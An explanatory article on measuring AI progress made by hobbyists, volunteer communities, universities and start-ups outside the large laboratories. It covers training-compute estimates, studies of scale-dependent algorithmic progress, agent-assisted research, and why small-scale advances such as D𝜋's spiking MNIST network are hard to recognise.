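# Monitoring AI progress outside the large laboratories and disclosing independent research

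## What is AI progress outside the large laboratories?

Almost all AI today runs on neural networks. The large laboratories are the few companies that train models at or near the limit of what AI can do, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most attempts to track AI progress focus on these laboratories. But anyone with a suitable computer can study neural networks, and many people do so in university groups, small start-ups and online volunteer communities, or alone after work.

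This independent research runs on a tiny fraction of what the large laboratories spend. It still interests people who expect or fear rapid change in AI, because a better way of training a network is easy to copy. A company with thousands of times the computing power can read about a new method and try it the next day.

### Training and compute

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic containing adjustable numbers called parameters. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The parameters start out random, so the predictions are useless at first. In training, the model is run on text whose continuation is already known, and the error in its prediction, called the loss, is measured. The training program then works backwards through the chain to find which way to move each parameter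 to reduce the loss, and moves them all slightly. A training run repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens.

That first stage is called pretraining. Commercial models then go through a second stage, reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that reinforcement learning teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Most independent projects stop after pretraining or do only a little reinforcement learning.

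Compute is the amount of calculation that all this takes. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. For language models of the common type there is a rule of thumb, which the European Commission (2025) gives in its guidelines for AI developers:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

In the rule C ≈ 6PD, C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The start-up Magic explains the 6 in a footnote to *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). For each token, the forward pass takes two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about twice as many, which adds four. The rule leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the text the model reads at once, but this is usually a small share of the total. For models that use only some of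 their parameters for each token, P counts only the parameters used.

The Commission also accepts a second, hardware-based method, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed and the fraction of that speed they reached. Both methods measure the training of one model and leave out the months of failed experiments that may have come before it. The Commission tells developers that they need not count such exploratory research.

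### A model for $998

In September 2026 Hugo Vergnes described a language model that he had built from scratch as an evening project (Vergnes (2026), in *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998*). He debugged it on a single consumer graphics card and then rented eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips for the real run, which took 43 hours and cost $998. The model has 3.848 billion parameters and Vergnes trained it on 65.3 billion tokens, so

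6 × 3.848 × 10⁹ × 65.3 × 10⁹ ≈ 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP.

A common yardstick for the largest models is 10²⁶ FLOP, which some laws use as a threshold. Vergnes's run used about 1/66,000 of that. Nobody could have worked this out from the number of parameters alone. Another model with 3.8 billion parameters, one of the Commission's worked examples, was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens and took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, fifty times as much as Vergnes used.

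10²⁶ is not necessarily the amount a leading model needs. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), though the strongest may have taken more. The gap between an evening project and a commercial model may therefore be well under 66,000-fold in some cases, but it is still enormous.

Vergnes's $998 model scored 0.384 on CORE, a benchmark that combines 22 tests for comparing models into one score, where 0 is what guessing would get and 1 is perfect. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, scores 0.2565. One person working in the evenings comfortably beat a model that had been near the limit of the field seven years before and had cost about $43,000 to train, by a later estimate. GPT-2 is very old by the standards of AI, though, and its text drifted off topic after a few paragraphs. The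 result shows how far the cost of a given ability has fallen, but Vergnes is still far behind the companies whose models now do software engineering work.

### Where the improvement comes from

Models get better for three reasons. People use more compute, by making the model bigger or training it on more text. They find better methods, such as a different layout for the network or a better rule for adjusting the parameters. They also find better data.

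Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a model reach the same performance with less compute. Anson Ho describes the usual way to express it in a 2026 newsletter from Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI. If a new method reaches the old score with half the compute, its efficiency gain is 2. Multiplying that gain by the compute used gives "effective compute". A group with 10²¹ FLOP and the new method therefore does as well as a group with 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and the old one.

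The sources are hard to separate in practice. Ho thinks that most of what people measure as algorithmic progress may come from better data, which would make the name misleading. One of his examples is DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one. It kept 97% of the larger model's abilities for about 3% of the training compute, and much of that saving came from having a good model to imitate. Other gains appear only when a method is used with a large amount of compute. Estimates of the overall pace range from a factor of 1.1 a year to a factor of 300. Ho's best guess is that the compute needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50.

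Costs are also hard to compare across years because a dollar buys more computation each year. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher and teacher, maintains nanochat, a small public code base for training language models that was the main inspiration for Vergnes's project. In January 2026, nanochat passed GPT-2's CORE score in about three hours for $73, roughly 600 times less than GPT-2 originally cost to train. In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, Karpathy (2026) credits newer chips, faster software, better algorithms and cleaner training text, but doesn't say how much each contributed. Algorithmic progress therefore explains only part of the 600-fold reduction. The same caution applies to Vergnes's result. His model scored clearly higher than an earlier nanochat model that cost about as much (0.384 against 0.310), but he notes that his newer chips provided more computation per dollar.

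### Who does independent research

The people outside the large laboratories have little in common except that they are outside. Their budgets alone span several orders of magnitude.

Hobbyists run the smallest projects, and these three did not set out to advance the field. The developer behind StentorLabs' *Stentor3 50M* is fourteen years old, works on a laptop and spent nothing. Constantin (2026), in *Making a vintage LLM from scratch*, describes spending about $80 on a model trained only on texts from before 1900, because it was fun and he learns only by doing things himself. Vergnes gives much the same reason.

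Volunteer communities sometimes make progress in AI. The best known works on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on standard hardware. Karpathy says that most of nanochat's improvements came from there. Other volunteers pool computing power. *Training a 2.7B MoE from scratch for $200* describes how a few people took turns training a model called NanoColibri, one rented chip at a time, and kept a public ledger of who had trained what. On a much larger scale, Clark reported in *ImportAI 449* that about twenty participants, each with eight B200 chips, trained Covenant 72B together over the internet. The organisers did not vet who could join.

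University groups have salaries and some equipment, but seldom the money for a commercial-sized training run. Wenguang Chen's group, which calls itself a "poor lab", used consumer graphics cards to train a family of models with about two billion parameters, the best of them for under $6,900 (Chen (2026), in *Puro-2B*). The group estimates that Meta's somewhat larger Llama-3.2-3B cost over $1.5 million. The motive is scientific, because a researcher who wants to find out how the order of the training text affects the finished model has to control the whole process, which is not possible with a downloaded model. Academic work of this kind need not contain a new idea. *Speedrunning GPT3*, a 2026 conference paper, describes training a model close to the original GPT-3 in quality for $5,600 to $10,000, using techniques that, according to its abstract, were already known.

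Start-ups are at the top of the range and aim to build a product. Magic, which wants to build AI that does AI research, says its training recipe is more than ten times as efficient as those behind the leading open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). Its largest training run of the current generation cost about $4 million.

| Model | Described by | Cost of the run | Training compute (FLOP) | Times smaller than 10²⁶ |
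|---|---|---|---|---|
| NanoColibri | *Training a 2.7B MoE from scratch for $200* | $180–260 | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ | 9 million |
| little-lm 3.8B | Vergnes | $998 | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 66,000 |
| Puro-2B | Chen | under $6,900 | up to 1.7 × 10²² | 6,000 or more |
| Covenant 72B | Clark | – | 4.8 × 10²³ | 210 |
| Magic's V5 | Magic | about $4 million | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 61 |

All the compute figures are calculated with the 6 × P × D rule. The first and last rows differ by a factor of about 150,000, which is larger than the gap between Vergnes and 10²⁶. "Outside the large laboratories" covers both a group of friends sharing a rented chip and a company within two orders of magnitude of the largest models.

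Publishing habits vary as much as budgets do, and they roughly follow motives. Chen's group released its data, code and finished models, as academics often do, since their careers depend on other people using their work. Constantin also put everything online. The speedrunners routinely share their code but often write nothing else. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, a post on the forum LessWrong, many of the improvements behind that drop had appeared only in the project's code repository. Herman Brunborg announced a far bigger improvement, from 39.9 seconds to 6.7, in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, which he posted on his personal website in October 2026. Magic, which has something to sell, is more guarded. It publishes detailed measurements of how good its recipe is and says the gain came from tens of changes to the network, the training procedure and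 the data, but it does not give the recipe.

Magic resembles the large laboratories in this respect. When the independent evaluator METR studied how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers" (METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)).

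### Seeing progress and revealing it

The subject involves two main questions. The first is whether a government, a safety researcher or a curious member of the public can notice an important advance when it comes from a university group or someone working at home. The second is whether the person who made the advance should tell anyone, and if so, whom.

The answers to the two questions depend on each other. An observer who reads only conference papers will miss much of the speedrun. Reading code repositories and personal websites as well will turn up Brunborg, but not results that were never written down, and some people hold back on purpose. In the comments under the LessWrong post on the speedrun, one reader says that they have long followed work on AI capabilities but avoid sharing their own thoughts about it online, so as not to advance the field, unless they can tell that safety would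 gain more. Nobody knows how many others do the same. If researchers mostly withhold the results they think most powerful, the public record is least complete for the results an observer most needs to see, and a year with few public results could mean either that little happened or that people kept their work to themselves.

The risk of publishing a better training method also depends partly on who could use it unobserved. In December 2026, the LessWrong user backslashN recalled the reasoning behind Plan A, a proposal for an international agreement on AI, in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Researchers could safely publish algorithmic progress under the plan because somebody would be monitoring every computing cluster big enough to turn it into a dangerous model. backslashN had just read that most of Anthropic's recent models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and worried that unmonitored clusters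 would soon be big enough to produce a dangerous model, if they were not already.

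## Can a small group make an advance that matters?

A new method from a small group could matter if the group used it to train a much better model than its budget would normally allow, or if a large laboratory copied it.

Some researchers doubt that small groups often make advances that matter. They argue that the methods behind modern AI work well only with a lot of compute, so someone with a few thousand dollars can improve an existing method but will neither benefit from the next big idea nor recognise it. Others reply that people found many of today's standard methods on modest hardware. A few expect a different kind of learning algorithm that would need very little compute.

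### Gains that grow with compute

The doubters' case rests on scale-dependent advances, methods whose benefit is small in small models and grows with compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up numbers for mixture of experts, a network layout in which only some parts of the network work on each token. Suppose this layout cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a training run of 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. A hobbyist doing the smaller run would save about a tenth of the cost and might not notice. A company planning to spend $100 million on the larger run would save $75 million.

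The best-measured real example is the Transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017 and nearly all language models now use. It compares each token directly with the tokens before it, an operation called attention. The older LSTM network read tokens one at a time and carried a running summary forward. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small versions of both, with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly poor loss, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The team estimated the gap at about 77 times at the compute levels of 2017.

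The gap widens because of how loss falls with compute. The loss above the floor that no amount of training can remove is roughly proportional to C^(−a), where C is compute and the exponent a depends on the method. If a new method has a larger exponent b, switching to it reduces the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor proportional to C^(1 − a/b). If a is three-quarters of b, this saving grows as the fourth root of compute, so a developer with 10,000 times as much compute gets ten times the saving. If the two exponents are equal, every developer saves the same factor.

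Gundlach and colleagues also took a small modern Transformer and replaced its components one at a time with older ones. Each modern component gave a gain of less than a factor of 2, and together they helped models of different sizes about equally. Because the gains overlapped, all the tested changes together, including the switch from the LSTM, gave a factor of 7.9 rather than the 21.7 expected from multiplying the separate gains.

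The only other scale-dependent change they identified corrected an earlier mistake. In 2020 Kaplan and others had advised developers to use extra compute mostly to train bigger models. In 2022 a DeepMind team found that model size and the amount of training text should grow together. Following the earlier advice wasted little compute in small runs but more in large ones.

The team then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, its figure for 2023 compute budgets. At that scale, about a decade of better methods amounts to a 3,360-fold saving in compute over an LSTM. The Transformer accounts for a factor of 352, the 2022 correction for 3.7, and everything else for about 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same period may have brought only a 20-fold saving, less than the 32-fold hardware gain that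 Moore's law gives over ten years. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that big developers gained far more from algorithmic progress than small ones did.

This is the strongest evidence on the doubters' side, but it involves a long extrapolation. The curves start at 10¹⁶ FLOP and the conclusion is about runs a million times larger, so a small error in an exponent becomes a large error in the saving. But the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain when the team changed the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction. Nobody has spent years tuning large LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. The team also ran no experiments on training data, which Ho suspects is behind most of what people call algorithmic progress. The 3,360-fold gain is much smaller than the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and others had estimated for the same years, which leaves a factor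 of 6.5 unexplained.

The "small" scale here is also very small. NanoColibri's volunteers used about a thousand times 10¹⁶ FLOP, for around $200. Vergnes's $998 run was only about nine times smaller than the 2023 budget in the extrapolation. If the curves are right, a hobbyist in 2026 already gets most of the benefit of the Transformer. Hobbyists might miss out on newer methods that help only at 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP, and the study stops at 2023, so it doesn't cover any later ones.

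Small developers also have other sources of improvement. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026), an AI safety researcher, roughly breaks down the 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 that Karpathy reported into four factors: 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from fitting the software to the chips, and 8 from better data. Byrnes, who says he has no experience training language models, wanted only to check that the total was plausible. If his breakdown is roughly right, most of the fall came from chips and text that anyone can now rent or download.

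### Testing methods in small models

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues at the University of Chicago tested individual methods directly in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). They divide advances into compute-dependent (scale-dependent) ones and compute-independent ones, which help at every scale. They trained a scaled-down GPT-2 at two sizes, about 50 million and 110 million parameters, adding one method at a time, and compared the number of training steps each version needed to reach a given loss. A gain of 2 means half the steps, and a gain below 1 means the method made training less efficient.

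| Method | What it does | Predicted type | Gain at 50M | Gain at 110M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | shares stored values to save memory | dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | compares each token with only some earlier ones | dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range | independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embedding (RoPE) | encodes how far apart two tokens are | independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
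| FlashAttention | does the same attention calculation faster on the chip | independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| The last three together | | independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The two compute-dependent methods harmed the smaller model and barely harmed the larger one. That fits the prediction, but neither method helped at any size tested. The combined gain from the compute-independent methods should have stayed about the same as the model grew, but it fell by nearly half when the model roughly doubled in size.

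Neither trend deserves much weight. The experiment covered only two model sizes, and the runs stopped after 50,000 steps, whereas a full-size version of the same model needs about 600,000 to finish learning. FlashAttention leaves the mathematics unchanged, so its gain of 1.06 in the smaller model is probably noise, which suggests how large the noise is. The sparse attention results in the larger model are inconsistent, because the loss was clearly lower than the unmodified version's (3.418 against 3.542) but the reported gain is below 1.

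The team bases its larger estimates on other people's published results. It estimates a gain of 20 to 50 for the Transformer and 7 to 11 for mixture of experts, compared with about 1.7 each for RoPE and layer normalisation. The figure of 11 comes from comparing two companies' training times on different chips. Gundlach and colleagues use a factor of 2 for mixture of experts. Josephson, who worked on the Chicago study, suggests in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that compute-dependent advances may account for 99% of the total historical gain. Josephson also says that nearly all the compute-dependent advances the team found were the Transformer and its derivatives, so both studies depend heavily on a single invention.

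### What it takes to find a method

Inventing the Transformer did not take much compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, added up every training run reported in the original paper and got about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, all of it on one machine with eight chips. Vergnes used nearly forty times as much on one evening project. Even on those eight chips, the Transformer was visibly better, matching the best earlier translation systems with at least 20 times less compute. A method can therefore be scale-dependent and still look very good on one machine. Google's researchers had colleagues and resources that a hobbyist lacks, but the experiments they reported would now be cheap to run.

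Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examined 36 pretraining methods used in two leading open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each method, he estimated the total compute and hardware speed of the experiments in the paper that introduced it. A quarter of the methods needed negligible compute. Most of these were more efficient ways of doing the same calculation, so researchers could check that the results matched without training a whole model, although some needed many chips for a short test.

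Barnett then found that about half of the 36 would still have been possible if each project had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2. The same is true of a limit of eight Nvidia H100 chips, the hardware on which Karpathy trains nanochat.

In some respects, these figures overstate what small groups can do. Barnett could count only published experiments, which leaves out failed attempts and, often, the later and larger tests that persuaded companies to trust a method. He also had to leave out whatever OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not publish. In another respect, the figures understate what small groups can do, because researchers with plenty of compute have little reason to save it and might have managed with less.

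The trend is less encouraging for small groups. Among methods that needed a non-negligible amount of compute, that amount grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than computation gets cheaper. If that continues, the median method will need 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028. Magic's largest run was of that order and cost about $4 million. A well-funded start-up could keep up, but not a university group like Chen's.

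Josephson and Davidson disagree about what this means. Davidson has argued that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few organisations can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment inside the large laboratories may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. That is enough to reveal many scale-dependent effects, and far more than most outsiders have. The reply is convincing for hobbyists, but a group with a few million dollars can run experiments of that size.

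Large companies do adopt methods from small groups, and they adopted two of those in the Chicago tests. One was RoPE, which Jianlin Su and colleagues at Zhuiyi Technology, a company in Shenzhen, proposed in 2021. A Transformer's attention does not account for word order by itself, so the network needs another signal of each token's position. RoPE rotates each token's internal representation by an angle that depends on its position, so when the network compares two tokens, the result depends on the distance between them. EleutherAI, a volunteer research community, tested the method and publicised it in English the same year, and Meta later built it into its Llama models.

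Tri Dao and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, introduced FlashAttention in 2022. They noticed that chips spend much of their time moving numbers in and out of slow memory. Their program splits the attention calculation into blocks small enough to stay in the chip's fast memory. In the original tests, it ran two to four times as fast as the standard version and could handle texts about four times as long. Sanderson and colleagues measured a smaller speed-up for whole training runs, of 1.3 to 1.5 times. Barnett estimates that the original experiments used 6.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than half of what Vergnes used. The method is now standard in leading language models.

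Neither invention transformed AI by itself. A large laboratory that adopted both would have got cheaper training and models that handle longer texts, perhaps the equivalent of a few months of ordinary progress. But cutting the cost of a $100 million training run by a factor of 1.5 saves more than $30 million, and the inventors published the method for free. A small group can clearly make an advance that matters by publishing a method that large laboratories can adopt.

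### Compute at the frontier and below it

The other route, in which a small group builds a powerful model itself, looks harder. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They split the variation in scores on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions, into the parts explained by training compute, release date and developer, and an unexplained remainder. Ten times more compute was associated with a rise of 0.79 in the log-odds of a correct answer, equivalent to moving from a score of 50% to about 69%.

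Among the best-performing models, compute accounts for 80 to 90% of performance. Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, scored 30%. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best model of the last period, scored 85%, and its estimated training compute was almost 5,000 times as large. Over the same time, methods that spread across the whole field improved performance only as much as a 7.5-fold increase in compute would have.

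At lower levels of performance, methods matter much more. The compute needed for a modest score of 15% (corrected for guessing) fell about 50-fold among the ten main developers, and almost 8,000-fold once smaller developers are included. So the most efficient small developers did very well, though the typical small developer got less out of each unit of compute than any of the ten main developers. Efficiency also varied widely within companies. After adjusting for release date, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as models from the same developer at the 10th.

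As with DistilBERT, some of the apparent efficiency arises because the calculation leaves out the compute used to train any larger model that taught the small one.

The result for the frontier is also becoming outdated. The equation leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and now dominate the field. The compute figures for several closed models are outside estimates. Mertens and colleagues found the same pattern when they excluded those models, but their main comparison depends on GPT-4.5, which they put at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than a fortieth of that compute and are far more capable. Either the estimate for GPT-4.5 is much too high, or compute explains less of frontier performance than it did in early 2025. In both cases the frontier looks somewhat closer, though still well beyond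 a hobbyist's budget.

### What researchers look for

The history might also reflect what researchers were trying to do. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, set out the problem with two simple models. Let C stand for a system's capability, A for the quality of the algorithms and T for training compute. The usual assumption is

C = A × T,

so better algorithms help at any scale. At the opposite extreme is

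C = min(A, T) × T,

where better algorithms help only until A reaches T. After that, a developer with fixed compute gains nothing from further ideas. Cunningham and colleagues accept that the history looks more like the second equation than the usual assumption allows. But they suggest that this may be because companies were increasing their compute all along. A researcher who expects a run ten times larger next year looks for methods that will work well in it. Someone stuck with the same eight chips for a decade would look for something else, and the authors note that academic groups already do this to some extent.

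The suggestion is reasonable, but nobody has tested it properly. The nearest thing to a test is DeepSeek, a Chinese company working under American restrictions on chip exports. By its own account, it trained DeepSeek-V3 with 2.8 million chip-hours, against about 31 million for a comparable Llama model on better chips. Scarcity may well have encouraged the company to be efficient. But, as Josephson notes, its most important methods work best at scale, and 2.8 million chip-hours is still a lot of computing for independent research.

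Davidson makes a different point, about measurement. He asks whether AI could rapidly improve itself on a fixed stock of chips, and he thinks scale-dependence is a smaller obstacle to this than it seems. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP one year and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP the next. If the old methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. Part of that gain comes from the larger run, so to remove it the company can try the new methods at 10²⁵ FLOP and estimate how much compute the old methods would have needed to match the result. In Davidson's example the answer is 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which makes the new methods 2.5 times as efficient at that scale. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the correction is small when a company compares one year with the next.

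Gundlach and colleagues give the opposite case, in which the result depends on the choice of comparison. The efficiency of a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models appears to grow by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but doesn't grow at all relative to an ordinary Transformer.

Davidson's argument applies more strongly to the large laboratories than to anyone else. Their runs grow by a few times between generations, so a method that works this year will probably show most of its value immediately. An independent researcher may be working at a scale 10,000 or 100,000 times smaller than the one at which a company would use the same method. In Davidson's mixture-of-experts example, that gap in scale is the difference between 1.1 and 4.

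### A different kind of algorithm

All of this evidence concerns language models and their immediate ancestors. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) argues that it has little bearing on the most important case. He expects language models to stall before they match people at everything, including founding a large company with no human help. He thinks another kind of learning algorithm would then overtake them and need "frighteningly little" compute. He guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train a human-level system from scratch. If so, tens of thousands of people could do it, and monitoring a few companies with enormous data centres would be of little use.

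Byrnes bases his main argument on the human brain. The cortex, a fairly uniform sheet of tissue, learns language, science, engineering and business. Its design must be simple enough to fit in the genome, yet it copes with tasks that no ancestor ever faced. Nobody knows how it works, so there must be at least one powerful learning algorithm that people have not found. Byrnes thinks the obstacle is a missing idea rather than a shortage of chips.

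The compute estimate comes from an earlier post, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, in which Byrnes (2023) gave a 75% chance that a single high-end gaming card of that year could run a human-level system once somebody knew how to build one. He estimated that the brain performs at most about 10¹⁴ operations a second, close to the card's top speed of 8.3 × 10¹³. If such a card took twenty years to learn, about as long as a person does, it would perform about 5 × 10²² FLOP, only three times what Chen's university group used for Puro-2B and about a thirtieth of Magic's largest run.

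If Byrnes is right, many groups already have enough compute and lack only the new algorithm. One objection is that, with so much money at stake, somebody would have found it by now. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in such profitable technologies, but replies that people sometimes overlook simple ideas for a long time, as they did with wheels on suitcases. He also doubts that language models will find the algorithm themselves, and expects them to be only ordinary research tools in the search. If they do find it, the companies with the most language models have a good chance of getting there first.

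The hardware estimate is also open to doubt. A commenter under *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* pointed out that graphics cards reach their top speed only on dense blocks of multiplication, while brain activity is sparse and scattered. Imitating that activity on a card could take far more hardware than the raw count suggests. The brain shows that an efficient algorithm exists, but not that people are close to finding it.

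The history of language models gives Byrnes mixed support. He estimates that the core learning algorithm's efficiency has improved less than tenfold since 2018, excluding the Transformer and the 2022 correction. He takes this as a sign that researchers quickly get close to the limit of any one approach, so large jumps come only from changing the approach. But the one such jump on record, from the LSTM to the Transformer, most benefited the people with the most compute. A replacement that made compute almost irrelevant would have the opposite effect. One precedent can't rule that out, and Byrnes says such analogies are weak evidence. The possibility deserves attention mainly because existing ways of monitoring AI would be poor at detecting it.

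### One researcher with agents

The studies above mostly assume that people do the research. AI agents now write code, run experiments and diagnose failures, which could especially help small groups because they are short of staff as well as chips.

In October 2026 the start-up Mirendil announced a coding model, Mirendil-Base, that it said one researcher had built in three and a half months for under $10 million. The model has 100 billion to 500 billion parameters. According to *什么？一个人就能训练大模型，指标还能硬刚K3V4？* (2026), an account of the announcement by the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜, agents wrote more than 99% of the code. The researcher decided what to try and which results to trust, and stepped in when necessary. The researcher and the agents built the training software, network design and data processing from scratch, using only public data and no larger model as a teacher.

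Mirendil compared the model with five others on predicting code from new repositories piece by piece, where a lower loss is better. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 0.193 and Mirendil-Base came second with 0.222, ahead of GLM-5.3, DeepSeek-V4 and Nemotron. That is an impressive result for one person, but it is the company's own test, on the kind of text its model specialises in. Predicting code well is also different from completing a software task, which usually takes further training that Mirendil had only just begun. Kimi K3 had already been through that training, which tends to make a model worse at plain prediction, so the gap between the two may be wider than it looks.

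The headline cost may not include the final training run. 字母榜 lists the agents' usage, data processing and research experiments among the things the money covered, but does not mention the run. If the run was included, it can have used at most about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP at Magic's price per FLOP, or 4% of 10²⁶. If it was not, the total cost was higher than the headline figure.

Mirendil is also an unusual small group. Its founders, Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta, worked at Google and then at Anthropic, where Mehta built the first version of an internal platform for automating AI research. They raised $200 million at a valuation of $1 billion before they had a product (The Next Web, 2026). In this project, agents replaced most of a team of engineers, but the work still required chips and someone with enough experience to know which experiments were worth running.

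A more controlled comparison suggests that agents soon run out of easy improvements. METR (2026) measured what agents and people achieve per dollar on the NanoGPT speedrun. Each further 1% of speed took very roughly $2,500 of human labour. Agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but Cunningham and colleagues report that their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. That result comes from a single run on one narrow task, and agents are improving quickly, so they may already get further before levelling off. For now, anyone, including an amateur, can buy the easy gains for the price of a good computer.

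OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Agents make a small group far more productive, but they may not narrow the gap between it and a large laboratory that runs thousands of them and has the compute to test what they find.

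## Why is a small-scale advance hard to recognise?

RoPE reached the large laboratories partly because EleutherAI tested it and explained it in English. Most new methods don't get this kind of help. Anyone hoping to spot an important one has to find it among thousands of others and then decide whether it works, usually from experiments too small to settle the question.

### What observers miss

Researchers post tens of thousands of machine-learning papers a year and even more code, which is more than anyone can read. Even a narrow topic is hard to follow. In June and October 2025, two papers described small networks that solve puzzles by repeatedly revising their answers. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) reviewed this line of work in November 2026 and cited more than twenty papers from that year alone, some of which contradicted each other.

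Databases of notable AI models are shorter, but their compilers usually choose models that were very large, set a record, or attracted many users or citations. A clever method tested on a tiny network may meet none of these conditions. By the time it has enough citations to qualify, the large laboratories have probably read about it.

Some work is never published. Companies such as Magic keep their methods private, and some individuals withhold their work for fear of speeding up AI. Researchers also seldom write up their failures, so someone who comes across a promising idea can't tell whether others have already tried it and given up.

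Small experiments mislead in both directions. Some good methods look bad in small models, as sparse attention did in the Chicago tests. Mixture of experts is a standard part of large language models such as DeepSeek-V3, but *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) reports that adding it to a puzzle-solving network with a few million parameters made the network much worse at new puzzles. Adding ordinary layers also made it worse. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples instead of learning the rule behind them. Someone who had worked only on networks like this one would have had good reason to reject mixture of experts.

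A method can also do well on an easy test but fail on a harder one, and finding out whether it will fail can take a lot of work.

### D𝜋's network

On 1 January 2022, a researcher using the name D𝜋 published a LessWrong post describing a network that learned to read handwritten digits in an unusual way, and shared the code. He said he had spent 20,000 hours of his own time on the work over six years. Voters gave the post 40 points, about the same as a review of the film *Don't Look Up* posted that month.

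D𝜋 tested the network on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of digits, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Most image programs use convolutions, which look for the same small patterns all over an image and so build in some knowledge of how images are structured. D𝜋 wanted a general learning method, so he used the permutation-invariant version of the test, which applies the same random shuffle to the pixels of every image. The result looks like noise to a person. A network can still learn which pixels tend to be bright together, but it can't make use of lines, curves or neighbouring pixels.

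D𝜋's network has ten groups of artificial neurons, one for each digit. Each neuron has ten connections to pixels. When a connected pixel is on, the neuron adds the weight of that connection to a running total. When the total passes a threshold, the neuron "spikes" and resets the total to zero. The network's answer is the digit whose group spikes most. Because a pixel can only be on or off, the program shows each image four times, each time with a different brightness cut-off.

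Training uses no backpropagation, the backwards calculation that almost all other networks rely on. The program simply raises the active weights in the correct group by a fixed amount, or lowers those in a wrong group. D𝜋 thought the important question was when to do this. The correct group learns only when its error is among the worst 5% so far, and a wrong group only when its error is among the worst 0.66%. To find the 5% mark without storing every past error, the program keeps a marker that moves up 19 steps whenever an error exceeds it and down one step otherwise. If p is the share of errors above the marker, it settles where

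19p = 1 − p,

which gives p = 5%.

With 750,000 connections, the network got 98.9% of the test images right. A version with 80,000 connections got more than 98.6%. D𝜋 called this state of the art and pointed out that a conventional network with a similar score had over three million parameters.

Some readers checked the claim. One compiled the code, ran the smaller version for several hours on ordinary processors and got about 98.5% accuracy. D𝜋 replied that the accuracy had slipped after its peak because one setting was too high for a network of that size, and he corrected it. Another reader began translating the program into Python so that more people could experiment with it, but the first complete version was slow and, by the translator's account, probably had bugs. A reader who ran further experiments found that the network never became accurate without a minimum threshold for learning,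 which D𝜋 had put in the code but barely mentioned in the text. D𝜋 explained that he worked in complete isolation and that some things were too obvious to him to mention. Anyone who had rebuilt the network from his description alone would probably have failed and might have concluded that the idea didn't work.

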